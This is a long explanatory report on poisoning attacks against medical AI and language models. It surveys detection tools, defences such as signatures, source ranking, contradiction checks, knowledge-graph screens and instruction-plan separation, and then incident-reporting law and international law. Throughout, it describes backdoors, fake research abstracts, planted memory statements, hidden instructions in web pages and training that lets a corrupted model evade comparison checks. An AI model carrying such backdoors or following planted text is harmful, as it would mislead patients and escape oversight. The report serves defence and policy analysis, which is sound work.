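A hospital that fine-tunes its own model can look for poison before training begins. Afane, Satyam and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, do this by measuring how strongly each word pushes a model toward a particular label, such as a diagnosis. They first train a small temporary model on the suspect data. For a word *w* in an example *x*, they compute

*S*(*w*, *x*) = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *w*)

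where *f* is the temporary model's score for that label. They average *S* over all the examples that contain the word and carry the label. SCOUT then deletes the labelled examples that contain the most influential words, and the hospital trains its real model on the rest.

In one test, the attacker used an ordinary symptom word to push three small models toward diagnosing high blood pressure. Without protection, the attack succeeded 69–96% of the time. The SCOUT defense reduced this to 25–31%, which would still leave many patients with a wrong diagnosis. In another test, an attack made medical chatbots steer patients to a particular clinic. SCOUT cut its success rate from 31–100% to 0–52%.

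Afane and colleagues report no separate false-alarm rate. SCOUT flags every word above a chosen percentile of influence, so it will flag some words even in clean data, and in medical records the most influential words may be genuine symptoms. Accuracy on normal inputs is an indirect check on false alarms. In the blood-pressure test, accuracy fell by one to two percentage points for two of the models but rose from 78.8% to 93.9% for the third, which is hard to explain.

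SCOUT also has to be given the label the attacker is targeting, or it has to check each label in turn. The team tested it with 5% to 10% of the data poisoned, mostly on models that choose from a fixed list of labels instead of writing free text. SCOUT added 19% to 32% to the training time. It can't inspect a finished model, so it would not help a hospital that downloads a model that already has a backdoor.

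### Comparing a model with an earlier version

If a trusted earlier version exists, a tester can ask both versions the same questions and study the answers that changed. But harmless training also changes many answers. Tian and Rizoiu compared two copies of a model given the same training, except that one had learned a false capital for Spain. Their MMLU scores differed by only 0.3 points, but on 1,492 of the 14,042 questions, one copy was right and the other wrong. Hardly any of those questions can have been about Spain's capital.

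A fall in the overall score can also be mistaken for a sign of sabotage. The model that learned the false location of the spleen scored 8.0 points lower on MMLU than before training, but the copy trained on true documents fell by 7.8 points. To judge a change, a tester needs to know how much clean models differ from each other after similar training, and only the developer is likely to have such models.

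An attacker can also try to make the comparison useless by training the corrupted model to match the earlier version whenever the trigger is absent. Hughes and colleagues found that this worked for a backdoor that made answers negative in tone, at least in the smaller models. The same training mostly prevented them from planting a backdoor that removed refusals, and it ruined their 8-billion-parameter models. Even a perfect comparison would miss corruption already in the earlier version.

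Abtahi and colleagues propose a scheme called MEDLEY, which compares models from different suppliers as well as different versions. If one supplier's model starts to disagree with all the others, the hospital investigates that supplier. If all the current models agree with each other but differ from older ones, the likely explanation is a real change in medical knowledge. The second rule would fail if several suppliers had trained on the same false web pages. Staff would also have to distinguish suspicious patterns from normal disagreement, which Abtahi and colleagues estimate occurs in 3% to 5% of cases even among expert radiologists. Nobody has yet validated the scheme in a hospital.

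### How long hospitals might take to notice

Abtahi and colleagues also estimate how long various attacks on health care would go unnoticed. Their scenarios cover other kinds of AI besides language models:

| Where the attacker gets in | Estimated time to detection | Authors' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Staff feedback that trains an operating-room scheduler | 3–6 months | Medium |
| X-ray archive used to retrain a diagnostic model | 6–12 months | Medium |
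| Staff ratings that train a clinical assistant | 6–12 months | Medium |
| One hospital in a group that trains a shared model | Over a year | Medium |
| A supplier's base model | Over a year | Medium |
| Past records used to train an AI for rationing intensive care | Over a year | Low |
| Fake patients whose visits enter the medical records | Over a year, or never | Low |
| Past records used to train an organ-allocation system | 3–5 years | Low |

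These times are expert guesses. "Medium" means that studies in related fields support the scenario, and "low" means that the team extrapolated with considerable uncertainty. The paper nevertheless includes detection times in one summary of its "empirical findings". Researchers have instead measured how often poisoning works in the laboratory, with success rates from 60% to 95%, mostly on general test data and only partly on medical images.

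Privacy rules could lengthen the delays. To spot a group of fake patients, a hospital would have to look for patterns across many people's records. The US health privacy law, HIPAA, and the EU's data protection law, GDPR, both allow some analysis of this kind with conditions, but Abtahi and colleagues say most institutions avoid large-scale searches for fear of breaking the rules. They describe these obstacles as practical hurdles, not absolute legal barriers.

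The problem is greater when hospitals train a shared model without exchanging patient records, an arrangement called federated learning. Each hospital trains on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to the model. Privacy protections limit how closely the hospitals can inspect one another's changes, so even if they discover that the shared model is corrupted, they may not be able to tell which hospital was responsible.

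A corrupted model from a supplier is similarly hard to detect, because each hospital sees only a few of the injuries. If the model caused one extra serious bleed a year at each of 100 hospitals, no single hospital would be likely to notice, but the increase might be visible in their combined figures. Combining patient outcome data requires legal agreements and careful handling. Hospitals could much more easily share the results of test questions about invented patients, because those contain no real person's records.

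## Technical defences

Tests can miss a corrupted model, so defenders also need to keep false text out of the model and its sources, and to limit the damage if some gets in. Defences exist at every stage between a web page and an answer, but researchers have tested few of them against an attacker who knows how they work.

### Records and filters for training data

A provenance record shows where each training document came from, when the developer obtained it and which filters it passed. The record doesn't keep false text out, but once a bad source is discovered, the developer can use the record to remove that source's pages and identify the models trained on them. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* compares this to requiring drug makers to disclose the origin and handling of their ingredients. Keeping the record is mostly clerical work, but publishing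 the details helps attackers. Graf and colleagues note that open projects reveal their exact sources and share their filtering tools, so an attacker can practise against them.

Graf and colleagues estimate that planted comments could reach 0.13% of crawled pages. They propose three defences but test none of them. First, a developer could strip out comments or filter them separately from the article above them. This would block most planted comments but lose useful text, such as patients' accounts of side effects. Second, a developer could give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, which would penalise many harmless pages. Third, a developer could compare copies of a page from different crawls and treat newly added user text as riskier. This would raise many false alarms, because most new comments are genuine, and would miss comments present at the first crawl. Website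 owners could help too. WordPress runs 85.2% of the pages with comments, so changing its default settings might do more than any one developer's filter.

Filters that judge the text of training examples do badly when the poisoned examples look natural. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 planted examples into 5,040 ordinary mathematics examples and tested several filters. Most versions of the filters found none of the planted examples, and the best had an F1 of 0.378. That attack aimed to extract private data rather than plant a false belief, but a fluent false claim about a drug would pose the same problem.

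### TildeOpen and political judgement

Tilde, a Latvian language technology company, used a much blunter filter for TildeOpen, an open model with 30 billion parameters that covers 34 European languages. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026), the company first removed all pages from blacklisted web domains, including the Pravda network and Russian outlets under EU sanctions. It then sorted the remaining Russian text into 200 clusters of documents with similar vocabulary and discarded the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues. This content filtering removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

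The domain list is precise but misses copies on other sites. The topic filter catches them, but it discards a Russian dissident's account of the war along with the state's. Critics can fairly object that choosing which topics to delete, and in which language, is a political judgement. A government could use the same method to remove criticism of itself.

Bergmanis and colleagues reply that Russian law punishes public opposition to the war with up to 15 years in prison, so Russian web text about the war is one-sided by compulsion. They also say that excluding sanctioned domains is a legal obligation, not an editorial choice. The first point is a good reason to distrust the raw data, but the legal obligation covers only the domains, and Tilde still chose the topics itself.

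The filter's effectiveness is also unknown, because the team didn't train a comparison model without it or test the finished model for political bias. They accept that some propaganda may remain and that they may have lost cultural nuance. For medicine, a domain list is the better of the two tools, because deleting every document about vaccines would also remove the correct advice and leave the model with a data void.

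### Protecting and repairing the model

A digital signature protects a finished model on its way to the user. The developer computes the file's fingerprint and signs it with a secret key, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. An attacker who breaks into a download page can replace both the model and the fingerprint printed beside it, but can't forge the signature. Checking the signature would expose single-fact edits like those of Han and colleagues, and it costs almost nothing. A signature doesn't help if the model was corrupted before signing, or if the user never checks whose signature it is. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* cites PoisonGPT, an altered model that its makers posted on a public repository as a demonstration, under an account name one letter away from the real developer's.

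Weights and system instructions also need protection from insiders. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* recommends access controls, secure storage and logs. A hospital could also require a second person to approve every change. Software should enforce this rule, since the person who changed Grok's instructions bypassed the review. Keeping the instructions secret is a weaker protection. The same article cites an attack that raised the rate at which ten models leaked their instructions from 17.7% to 86.2% over several turns of conversation.

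The surest way to fix a corrupted model is to retrain it on clean data, but retraining is expensive and works only if the developer knows which data to remove. A hospital would usually do better to return to an earlier version it trusts.

Cheaper corrections have a mixed record. Fine-tuning on clean data removed most of the planted preference in Graf and colleagues' experiments, but it did not remove Hu and colleagues' backdoors. Tian and Rizoiu's repaired models could still make bad decisions. Correcting a single fact by editing the model is quick, but little evidence shows that the correction would survive the next round of training. A developer should therefore repeat the test after every update.

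### Approved sources and ranking

An operator can restrict an assistant's searches to an approved list, such as drug regulators, clinical guidelines and a licensed database of drug interactions. This would have kept out the blog posts about bixonimania, though perhaps not the *Cureus* article, since many lists would include peer-reviewed journals. The restriction also leaves the assistant without sources on subjects the list doesn't cover, and delays its access to new findings.

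An approved list also fails if the assistant can't read the pages on it. Many reliable publishers block crawlers because they want payment or control over their work. Suppose ten pages discuss a drug and one of them is false. If seven of the nine correct pages block crawlers, the false page becomes one of only three the assistant can read, with no further effort by the attacker. Paying publishers for access would fix this, and a hospital that needs only a few medical sources can probably afford it.

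A softer approach is to rank trusted sources higher without excluding the rest. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested this on 120 documents and ten questions, using reliability scores set by hand. The hostile documents were already labelled as coming from unreliable kinds of source, so ranking was likely to help, but it made the results worse for two of the ten questions.

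A deeper problem with ranking is that false statements phrased like the question can overcome a penalty on untrusted channels. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) planted 360 plainly worded false statements in an assistant's memory of past conversations, three for each of 120 questions. They made up 1.2% of the memory and cut the share of correct answers from 85% to 30%. The system scored stored items by similarity to the question and marked down those from untrusted channels. At the original setting, an untrusted item could overcome the penalty if its similarity was 0.175 higher than a trusted item's. Phrasing the false statements like the questions had raised their similarity by 0.32, so the penalty made no measurable difference.

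Karunanidhi then raised the penalty to 0.245, on a scale where similarity could contribute at most 0.45. An untrusted item now needed a lead in similarity of 0.245/0.45, or about 0.54. The false statements didn't have that lead, but hardly anything else from an untrusted channel did either. When the correct answers came through untrusted channels, none of them made it through the ranking, and accuracy fell to about 4%. In a hospital, the only mention of a patient's warfarin might be in a letter from an outside clinic, and a strict ranking could hide it. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many places untrusted items can take in the results instead of lowering their scores, but has not built this.

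### Agreement among sources

An assistant can also compare its sources with each other. In *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025), the assistant answers the question separately from each retrieved page, and a second, smaller model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The software then finds the largest group of pages whose answers don't contradict one another, preferring higher-ranked pages in a tie. The assistant writes its final answer from that group alone.

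In one test, one of ten pages contained a hidden instruction. When it was the top page, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on a set of general questions fell from 66.6% to 31.2%. With the ReliabilityRAG defence, accuracy was 66.0% without an attack and 59.6% with one. The defence barely reduces accuracy when there is no attack, but it takes extra time, because ten pages require ten extra answers and 45 comparisons. The models tested were small or are now old.

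The method's mathematical guarantee holds only if the attacker controls at most a fifth of the pages and the contradiction checker rarely errs. In a data void, false pages or AI-written copies of a single false page may be the majority, and the method would then discard the true page. It also misses omissions, because they don't contradict anything. For example, a page that recommends ibuprofen for back pain without mentioning warfarin doesn't contradict a page that warns against combining the two.

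### Separating instructions from evidence

Some designs limit what retrieved text can make an assistant do. In one called CaMeL, the assistant plans its actions from the user's request. Retrieved text can supply information for those actions but can't change the plan, so an instruction hidden in a web page can't make the assistant send an email or alter a prescription. A simpler but less reliable defence is to scan incoming text for anything that looks like an instruction. Karunanidhi's scanner caught 83% of hidden instructions and flagged 1.5% of harmless text that contained suspicious words.

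The same scanner accepted all 360 false statements, because a false sentence looks like a true one unless the scanner already has the correct answer to compare it with. CaMeL has the same weakness, since an assistant that treats a false dose as correct is still following its plan. Both defences are worthwhile against hijacking, but an attacker can mislead patients with false statements that contain no instructions.

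### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* describes how Alber and colleagues' knowledge-graph check works:

1. GPT-4 extracts the medical claims in a passage as triplets, each with a starting concept, a relation and a target, such as "aspirin, may treat, headache".
2. An embedding model finds the closest concepts and relation in the graph, so that "lung cancer" matches "lung carcinoma".
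3. Software looks up the resulting triplet. For a negative claim, such as "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke", it reverses the result.
4. The screen flags the passage if the graph doesn't support one of its claims.

The screen should flag a claim that ibuprofen does not interact with warfarin if the graph lists the interaction. But it will pass an answer that claims only that ibuprofen helps with back pain, because the claim is true and nothing in the passage mentions that the patient takes warfarin.

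The screen caught 91.9% of the harmful passages, which is its recall *R*, and had an F1 of 85.7%. Rearranging the formula for F1 gives the precision *P*, the share of alarms that are real:

*P* = F1 × *R* / (2*R* − F1) = 0.857 × 0.919 / (1.838 − 0.857) ≈ 0.80

Four alarms in five were therefore real, but only because most of the test passages were harmful. The screen also flagged about 56% of the harmless passages, a rate that can be estimated from the published figures. If *h* is the harmful share, the screen missed 0.081*h* of all passages and raised false alarms on about 0.225*h*. Its accuracy was 78.1%, so these errors add up to 0.219, which makes *h* about 71%. When people extracted the triplets by hand, the published figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 22%, but also a harmful share of 50%. Because the two harmful shares differ, both estimates are rough.

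In ordinary use, far fewer answers would be harmful, and most alarms would be false:

| Harmful share of answers | Real alarms, GPT-4 extraction | Real alarms, hand extraction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 32% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.16% | 0.42% |

At 1%, a pharmacist reviewing 1,000 answers would get about 570 alarms, nine of them real. Few people would keep reading them carefully. Much of the error comes from extraction and from gaps in the graph, which has 416,302 triplets. When the team tested the lookup on triplets from the graph and scrambled versions of them, F1 rose to 99.3%. A more complete graph and better extraction could therefore help a great deal, and models have improved since GPT-4.

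### Poisoning the graph

An attacker might also corrupt the graph. Yang, Xu and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (2024) with Scorpius, a system that writes fake research abstracts. They built a graph from 3.8 million real abstracts and used it to rank drugs for each disease. For 71.3% of the drug–disease pairs they tested, adding one fake abstract moved the promoted drug from the top 1,000 into the top ten.

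Alber and colleagues' screen may be easier to fool than a system that ranks drugs, because it looks up links, and a single false link is enough to support a false claim. In a simpler test, the Scorpius researchers took real abstracts and replaced the drug and disease names with those of an unrelated pair. One such abstract was enough to create a link between the drug and the disease for at least 30% of pairs. The screen's graph was also built by software from PubMed articles, so it could pick up a false link in the same way.

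One good reply to this objection is that an attacker would have to get the same false claim into both the assistant and the graph. Scorpius was also less effective against graphs built from peer-reviewed papers, and against larger and more varied ones. A strict filter for suspicious links greatly reduced the attack's effect, but it also removed many real links, which would give the screen even more false alarms. GPT-4 was poor at detecting the fake abstracts, missing 78.2% of them.

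A hospital could require two unrelated papers for every link, or have pharmacists maintain the entries for the most dangerous drugs by hand. Either would reduce coverage of new and rare drugs, which were also the easiest for Scorpius to promote.

### A second model as checker

A cheaper check is to have another model review each answer. How much this helps depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the chances that each accepts a false claim, and *ρ* the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that both accept it:

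P(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Two models with error rates of 10% and 5% would both be wrong 0.5% of the time if their errors were independent. If their errors had a correlation of 0.25, about what the team measured for models' written answers, both would be wrong 2.1% of the time. The maximum is 5%, which occurs when the weaker model is wrong every time the better one is.

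Models share errors partly because they learn from much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. Choosing a checker from another model family may help only slightly. In one of Gorbett and colleagues' comparisons, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced shared false acceptances only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another, shared acceptances rose slightly.

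Adding more models doesn't solve this either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Voting may work better where errors are more varied. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that agreement among independently trained models can be a good way to select answers to reasoning problems.

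A model that checks another model's answers is more likely to repeat its errors if both draw on the same false pages planted by an attacker. The checker is more useful if it relies on different evidence, such as a drug database, and has no web access.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. A tester gives two models a claim and its opposite, and if each model accepts both statements, the models share an error. But a model that has thoroughly absorbed a planted falsehood will accept the false claim and reject the true one, so this test will not detect the falsehood.

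### A design for one hospital assistant

The example design below is for a hospital assistant that answers staff questions about medicines and can draft changes to a patient's record. It assigns responsibility for each control. The design draws on the two checks before use and four layers during use in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, and adds the source and answer checks.

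| Stage | Control | Responsible | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a model | Signature, record of origin and changes, backdoor scan | IT security | Corruption before signing that the scan misses |
| Testing | Whole tasks on local cases, such as reviewing a list of medicines | Clinical governance committee | A false claim on an untested subject |
| Sources | Licensed drug database and approved guidelines, no open web search | Pharmacy | An error in an approved source |
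| Questions and documents | Login, limits on requests, scan for hidden instructions | IT security | Plain false statements |
| Answers | Interaction check against the patient's own medicines | Pharmacy | A drug missing from the patient's list |
| Actions | Clinician's approval before any change to a record | Treating clinician | Approval out of habit |

The drug interaction check matters most for warfarin. Ordinary software, rather than the language model, should compare every drug in the answer with the patient's medication list and issue a warning even if the assistant omits it. Many hospitals already have such software for prescriptions.

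The knowledge-graph screen would be too noisy to use on every answer. If the assistant gave 1,000 answers a day and each alarm took two minutes to review, the 570 alarms would take 19 hours. If the screen checked only answers about the most dangerous drugs, say 50 a day, it would raise about 28 alarms, which would take just under an hour to review.

A hospital should start with a narrow task, keep the previous version of the model and its instructions ready to restore, and log which documents the assistant read for each answer. Staff can use the log to trace a false answer to its source and find other patients that source may have affected. These measures don't protect a patient who asks a public assistant at home, who depends on the defences of the company that runs it.

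## Law, incident reporting and international response

Suppose EU regulators approve a new blood thinner, and somebody then publishes false web pages saying it is safe to take with ibuprofen. Few reliable pages cover the combination yet, so a popular assistant repeats the claim. Three months later, a national drug agency begins to suspect that the assistant has been giving planted advice.

### Who would notice

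The agency collects doctors' reports of drug reactions, so it might see a few reports of bleeding. But the doctors may not know that their patients had asked an assistant. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argue that such harm leaves no record outside the platform. They cite the man with bromide poisoning, whose doctors learned about ChatGPT only after days of treatment. The doctors could not retrieve the conversation, so they never found out exactly what ChatGPT had told him.

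Counting injuries would not help much either. In the earlier warfarin example, an attacker caused about eight extra serious bleeds among 100,000 patients. At the rate assumed there, those patients would have about 600 serious bleeds in three months anyway, and that total could easily vary by 24 in either direction by chance.

The company is much better placed to notice. It can search its logs for questions about the drug and see which pages the assistant read, but it needs a reason to look.

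### Who must be told

The EU's AI Act contains the rule that best fits this attack, but it doesn't apply yet. The rule will require makers of high-risk AI systems to take appropriate measures against data poisoning and model poisoning, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems on the market by those dates will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly.

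Even then, the duty would probably not apply to a general assistant, because the list of sensitive uses includes emergency patient triage and safety components in water and electricity supply, but not answering health questions.

The EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents took effect in August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those start in 2027 and 2028, so in practice it applies to almost nothing yet.

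The makers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties under the EU AI Act. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and provide adequate cybersecurity for their models, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the 2026 changes did not delay these duties. The definition of a serious incident quoted by DLA Piper (2025) includes a malfunction that indirectly leads to serious harm to someone's health. Drug advice planted in a model could therefore count as a serious incident once it had injured someone.

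A voluntary code of practice, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives deadlines for these reports. The table compares them with the rules for high-risk systems and medical devices.

| Rule | When it would apply to the assistant | Deadline after a death | Deadline after serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Only if the law classed it as high-risk, from December 2027 at the earliest | 10 days | 15 days |
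| EU code for general-purpose models | Now, if the company has signed and its model is in the most capable class | 10 days | 15 days |
| EU medical-device rules | Now, if the company sells it for a medical purpose | 10 days | 15 days (10 if unexpected) |
| US medical-device rules | Now, if the company intends it for diagnosis or treatment | 30 days | 30 days |

Under the code, the reporting deadline starts to run only when the company learns that its model was involved, so a company that never looks into a rumour might never have to report. The code limits this somewhat by requiring signatories to monitor news, social media and research for incidents, and to tell users about any direct channels for reporting them. The company's report must describe the outputs that led to the harm and the inputs behind them, which is the information the drug agency lacks.

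It is less clear whether the duty to protect a model's cybersecurity covers this attack, because the attacker did not break into anything. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the security rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Only the rules for high-risk systems mention poisoning.

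The company would have other reporting duties if the attack took a different route. If an intruder had changed the assistant's system instructions, the company might have to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days under the code. If the intruder had altered a patient's stored medication list, the change would be a personal data breach under EU data protection law. The company would normally have 72 hours to tell the data protection authority, and it would also have to tell the patient if the risk was high.

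### The gap for general assistants

In the EU and the United States, whether software is regulated as a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do. If a company sells an app for adjusting blood thinner doses, it has to show that the app is safe and report injuries. A company that offers a general assistant and tells users not to rely on it for diagnosis or treatment usually avoids these duties, even if millions of people ask it about their medicines.

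Regulators could challenge such a disclaimer, since marketing can also show what a maker intends. They would have a stronger case against a product that invites users to connect their medical records. But the present rule is defensible. If every assistant that can discuss ibuprofen counted as a medical device, companies might block health questions, and people without a doctor would lose a useful source of advice.

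DeVerna and colleagues point out that AI products for hospitals are at least used in a system with licensed staff, malpractice law and institutional review. Consumer chatbots are used without these safeguards.

### Who can order a change and warn users

The AI Act gives the drug agency no power to order the company to change the assistant's answers. Since July 2026, the European Union's amendments to the Act have made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most assistants whose maker also built the underlying model. A national authority responsible for AI can ask the Office to investigate, but must give good reasons to suspect that the company broke the Act. The Office then has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers, by which time the false advice could be seven months old.

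The EU's AI Office can demand access to a company's AI assistant, order the company to preserve its data, and inspect its premises in the EU. If the company refuses, the Office can impose daily penalties. But the Office uses these powers to enforce the AI Act, and a company whose assistant relied on a false web page may not have broken any rule in the Act.

The European Commission can also ask the maker of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, according to its *Article 93* page. That would be a drastic response to one false claim about one drug. The Commission can ask for narrower safety measures if an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk across the EU, but a few dozen cases of bleeding might not meet that standard.

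The quickest remedy would probably be for a drug agency to phone the company that runs the assistant. Few companies would want their assistant to keep giving dangerous advice after the agency had shown them the page it came from. Formal powers would matter more if the company disputed the evidence, or if investigators needed the company to keep logs it would otherwise delete.

US regulators could struggle to respond quickly to a corrupted assistant. The Food and Drug Administration can order the maker of a dangerous medical device to notify users or recall it, but it has no such power over an assistant that is not classed as a medical device. The Federal Trade Commission could act if the assistant's developer had misled consumers about its safety, but such a case can take years.

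Makers of medical devices warn users through safety notices, and EU product law lets authorities order a company to alert people at risk. Nothing comparable is routine for AI assistants, although their makers could warn users better than companies in almost any other industry. A drug company usually doesn't know who has bought its pills, but an AI company whose assistant gave false advice about a new blood thinner could search its logs for everyone who asked about the drug and send them a correction. The search would miss people who had deleted their chats or used the assistant without an account, and the company would need safeguards for searching health conversations.

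### What drug and aviation reporting could add

DeVerna and colleagues want people to have a right to their own health conversations with an AI system, so they can show a doctor. They also want companies to report harmful exchanges much as drug makers report adverse reactions, and to give independent researchers access to the systems. They propose that assistants answer health questions only from sources vetted by medical societies, and that lawmakers extend malpractice liability to chatbots.

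Some of these proposals are less new in Europe than in the United States. EU data protection law already entitles people to copies of their personal data, which should normally include their chats. DeVerna and colleagues acknowledge that legal rights can fail in practice, since large platforms have not given European researchers all the access that EU law requires.

Liability would encourage companies to defend their assistants but might discourage them from looking for attacks that nobody else had noticed. In May 2026 a court in Munich ordered Google to stop repeating false claims that its AI summaries had made about certain publishers, treating the summaries as Google's own statements. The ruling is preliminary and concerned harm to reputations, but DeVerna and colleagues argue that the same reasoning would apply to a chatbot's medical answers.

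Drug agencies find patterns by comparing reports. Let *a* be the number of reports linking one drug to one kind of injury and *n* the number of all reports about that drug. Let *c* and *m* be the same counts for other drugs. The proportional reporting ratio is

PRR = (*a*/*n*) / (*c*/*m*)

An agency could use the same calculation for assistants. If 8 of 1,000 reports about one assistant concerned bleeding, compared with 20 of 10,000 reports about the others, the ratio would be 0.008/0.002 = 4. That would justify an investigation but would not prove the assistant was at fault.

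Getting the reports is difficult. A 2006 review of studies found that doctors and patients typically fail to report about 94% of adverse drug reactions. At that rate, the eight bleeds in the warfarin example would produce about half a report on average, and an attack would have to cause more than 130 bleeds to produce eight reports.

Aviation may be a better model for reporting rare injuries because its reporting systems also collect near misses. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system in which pilots and controllers can report mistakes, usually without penalty if they report promptly and did not act deliberately. In the warfarin example, about 9,900 people acted on the false advice, and a professional intervened in about 5,740 of those cases. If pharmacists and doctors reported only 1% of these interventions, the agency would receive 57 reports, many times more than it would get from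 injuries. They would need to ask patients where the advice came from, which takes only a few seconds.

Aircraft carry flight recorders, and the equivalent for an AI assistant would be a record of the question, the answer, the model version, the system instructions and the pages the assistant read. The company that runs the assistant already has most of this, but an investigator would need assurance that nobody had altered it. Confidential reporting is less suitable for finding the attacker, since an insider who planted harmful advice would have no reason to report it. Aviation investigators pass suspected sabotage to the police, and health agencies would need a similar arrangement.

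### Official guidance on AI data

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, CISA and other agencies, including partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, published guidance on securing the data that AI systems use. They advise developers to get data from reliable sources, record where it came from, and use digital signatures and fingerprints to detect changes. The guidance also covers the expired-domain and Wikipedia-snapshot attacks that Carlini and colleagues described. In December 2025 the same US and Australian agencies published their principles for AI in industrial control.

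The guidance is voluntary, and fingerprints can't expose a page that was false from the start. Regulators could still use the guidance to decide what counts as reasonable protection against poisoning, because the AI Act doesn't list specific measures.

### The Paris Call and shared alerts

An attacker who misleads one assistant may have misled others with the same web pages, so companies and governments have good reason to warn each other. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that incident sharing came up in the G7's 2026 discussions. In November, governments and AI companies went further by signing a declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which calls for "tangible and immediate results" in areas that include incident reporting.

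The promise to share information about incidents in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) is weak. The signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious incidents and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", but they set no deadline and name no organisation to receive alerts. They mention cyber incidents, loss of control over AI and other early signs of serious harm. Planted drug advice might fit the last category, but a company could easily decide that it did not.

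*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six countries and ten companies as signatories of the declaration, while the Dutch government lists nine countries, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta. Google's absence matters for medicine because many people ask Gemini about their health. Stanciuc also reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the declaration is too weak to be effective.

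The governments agreed to offer secure channels for employees and others to report systemic risks without retaliation. If governments set them up, these channels could help against insiders, because an engineer who noticed an unexplained change to an assistant's instructions might use one to report it.

### Could it be an attack on medical services?

A state that planted harmful advice in an AI assistant during a war might violate the law of armed conflict, which requires warring parties to respect and protect hospitals and other medical units and forbids attacks on civilians. That law would not cover the same operation in peacetime.

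The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study by an international group of legal experts, extends the protection of medical units to computers and data that form an integral part of their work. A hospital's own assistant could qualify if staff used it to treat patients. A general assistant almost certainly would not, because it has many uses besides medicine, such as writing emails and computer code.

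Lawyers also disagree about what counts as an attack. The Tallinn Manual includes any cyber operation reasonably expected to injure or kill people. Advice intended to make patients bleed would seem to qualify. But a state could reply that it had only published false statements, as warring parties have always done, and that the patients chose to take the pills. This reply is weaker if the state chose the advice because it expected people to follow it and get hurt.

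France and Israel differ on when an operation that injures nobody counts as an attack. France said in 2019 that an operation can be an attack if it stops a system from providing its service, even temporarily. An Israeli government lawyer said in 2020 that loss of function is not enough without expected physical damage. If an attacker proved that it had corrupted a hospital's assistant and the hospital switched it off, France might call that an attack and Israel probably would not. The International Committee of the Red Cross argues that the duty to respect medical services also forbids interfering with their work in ways that fall short of an attack.

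If a state deliberately injures civilians through a general-purpose AI assistant, the ban on attacking civilians may already apply, whether or not the assistant counts as a medical service. The assistant's medical status therefore matters most when an operation disrupts care without directly hurting anyone.

In peacetime, a government would have to rely on more general rules, such as the ban on coercive interference in another state's affairs. States also disagree about these rules. France holds that a cyber operation can violate another state's sovereignty, while Britain has said that sovereignty alone does not create a separate rule against them.

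### Proving intent and deterring attackers

Before any of these rules can help, investigators must show who published the false pages and why, which the text alone rarely reveals.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why it is hard to attribute a false page to a state. Suppose a hostile state planted one in every 1,000 of the false pages about drugs. Investigators find a false page with a feature that is 20 times more common among the planted pages than among the others, such as text that makes sense only for machine readers. The odds rise from 1:999 to 20:999, so the chance that the state planted the page is still only about 2%. A second, independent clue of the same strength would raise it to 29%, and a third to 89%. In practice the clues are rarely independent, because a marketing firm might use the same hosting company, writing tools and publishing schedule as a state contractor.

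Evidence from outside the page is more persuasive. Logs might show that the same account edited the page and then repeatedly asked the assistant about the drug. Leaked plans, like those from the Social Design Agency that mention chatbots, would be better still. But intelligence agencies often can't publish their best evidence without revealing how they obtained it.

Even proving who corrupted an AI assistant may not establish a state's responsibility. Under international law, a state is generally responsible for a private group that acts on its instructions or under its direction or control. A chain of contractors and subcontractors makes those links harder to prove. Prosecuting a person for a war crime would also require proving intent, and a contractor could say that false information on a page about a new drug was an honest mistake.

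Threats of punishment are therefore unlikely to deter a careful attacker. Sanctions did not stop the Social Design Agency from making plans for 2026. Governments can probably do more by making attacks less useful, for example by having drug agencies publish clear, machine-readable advice on the day they approve a medicine. In the imagined case, this advice would have filled the data void before the false pages could.
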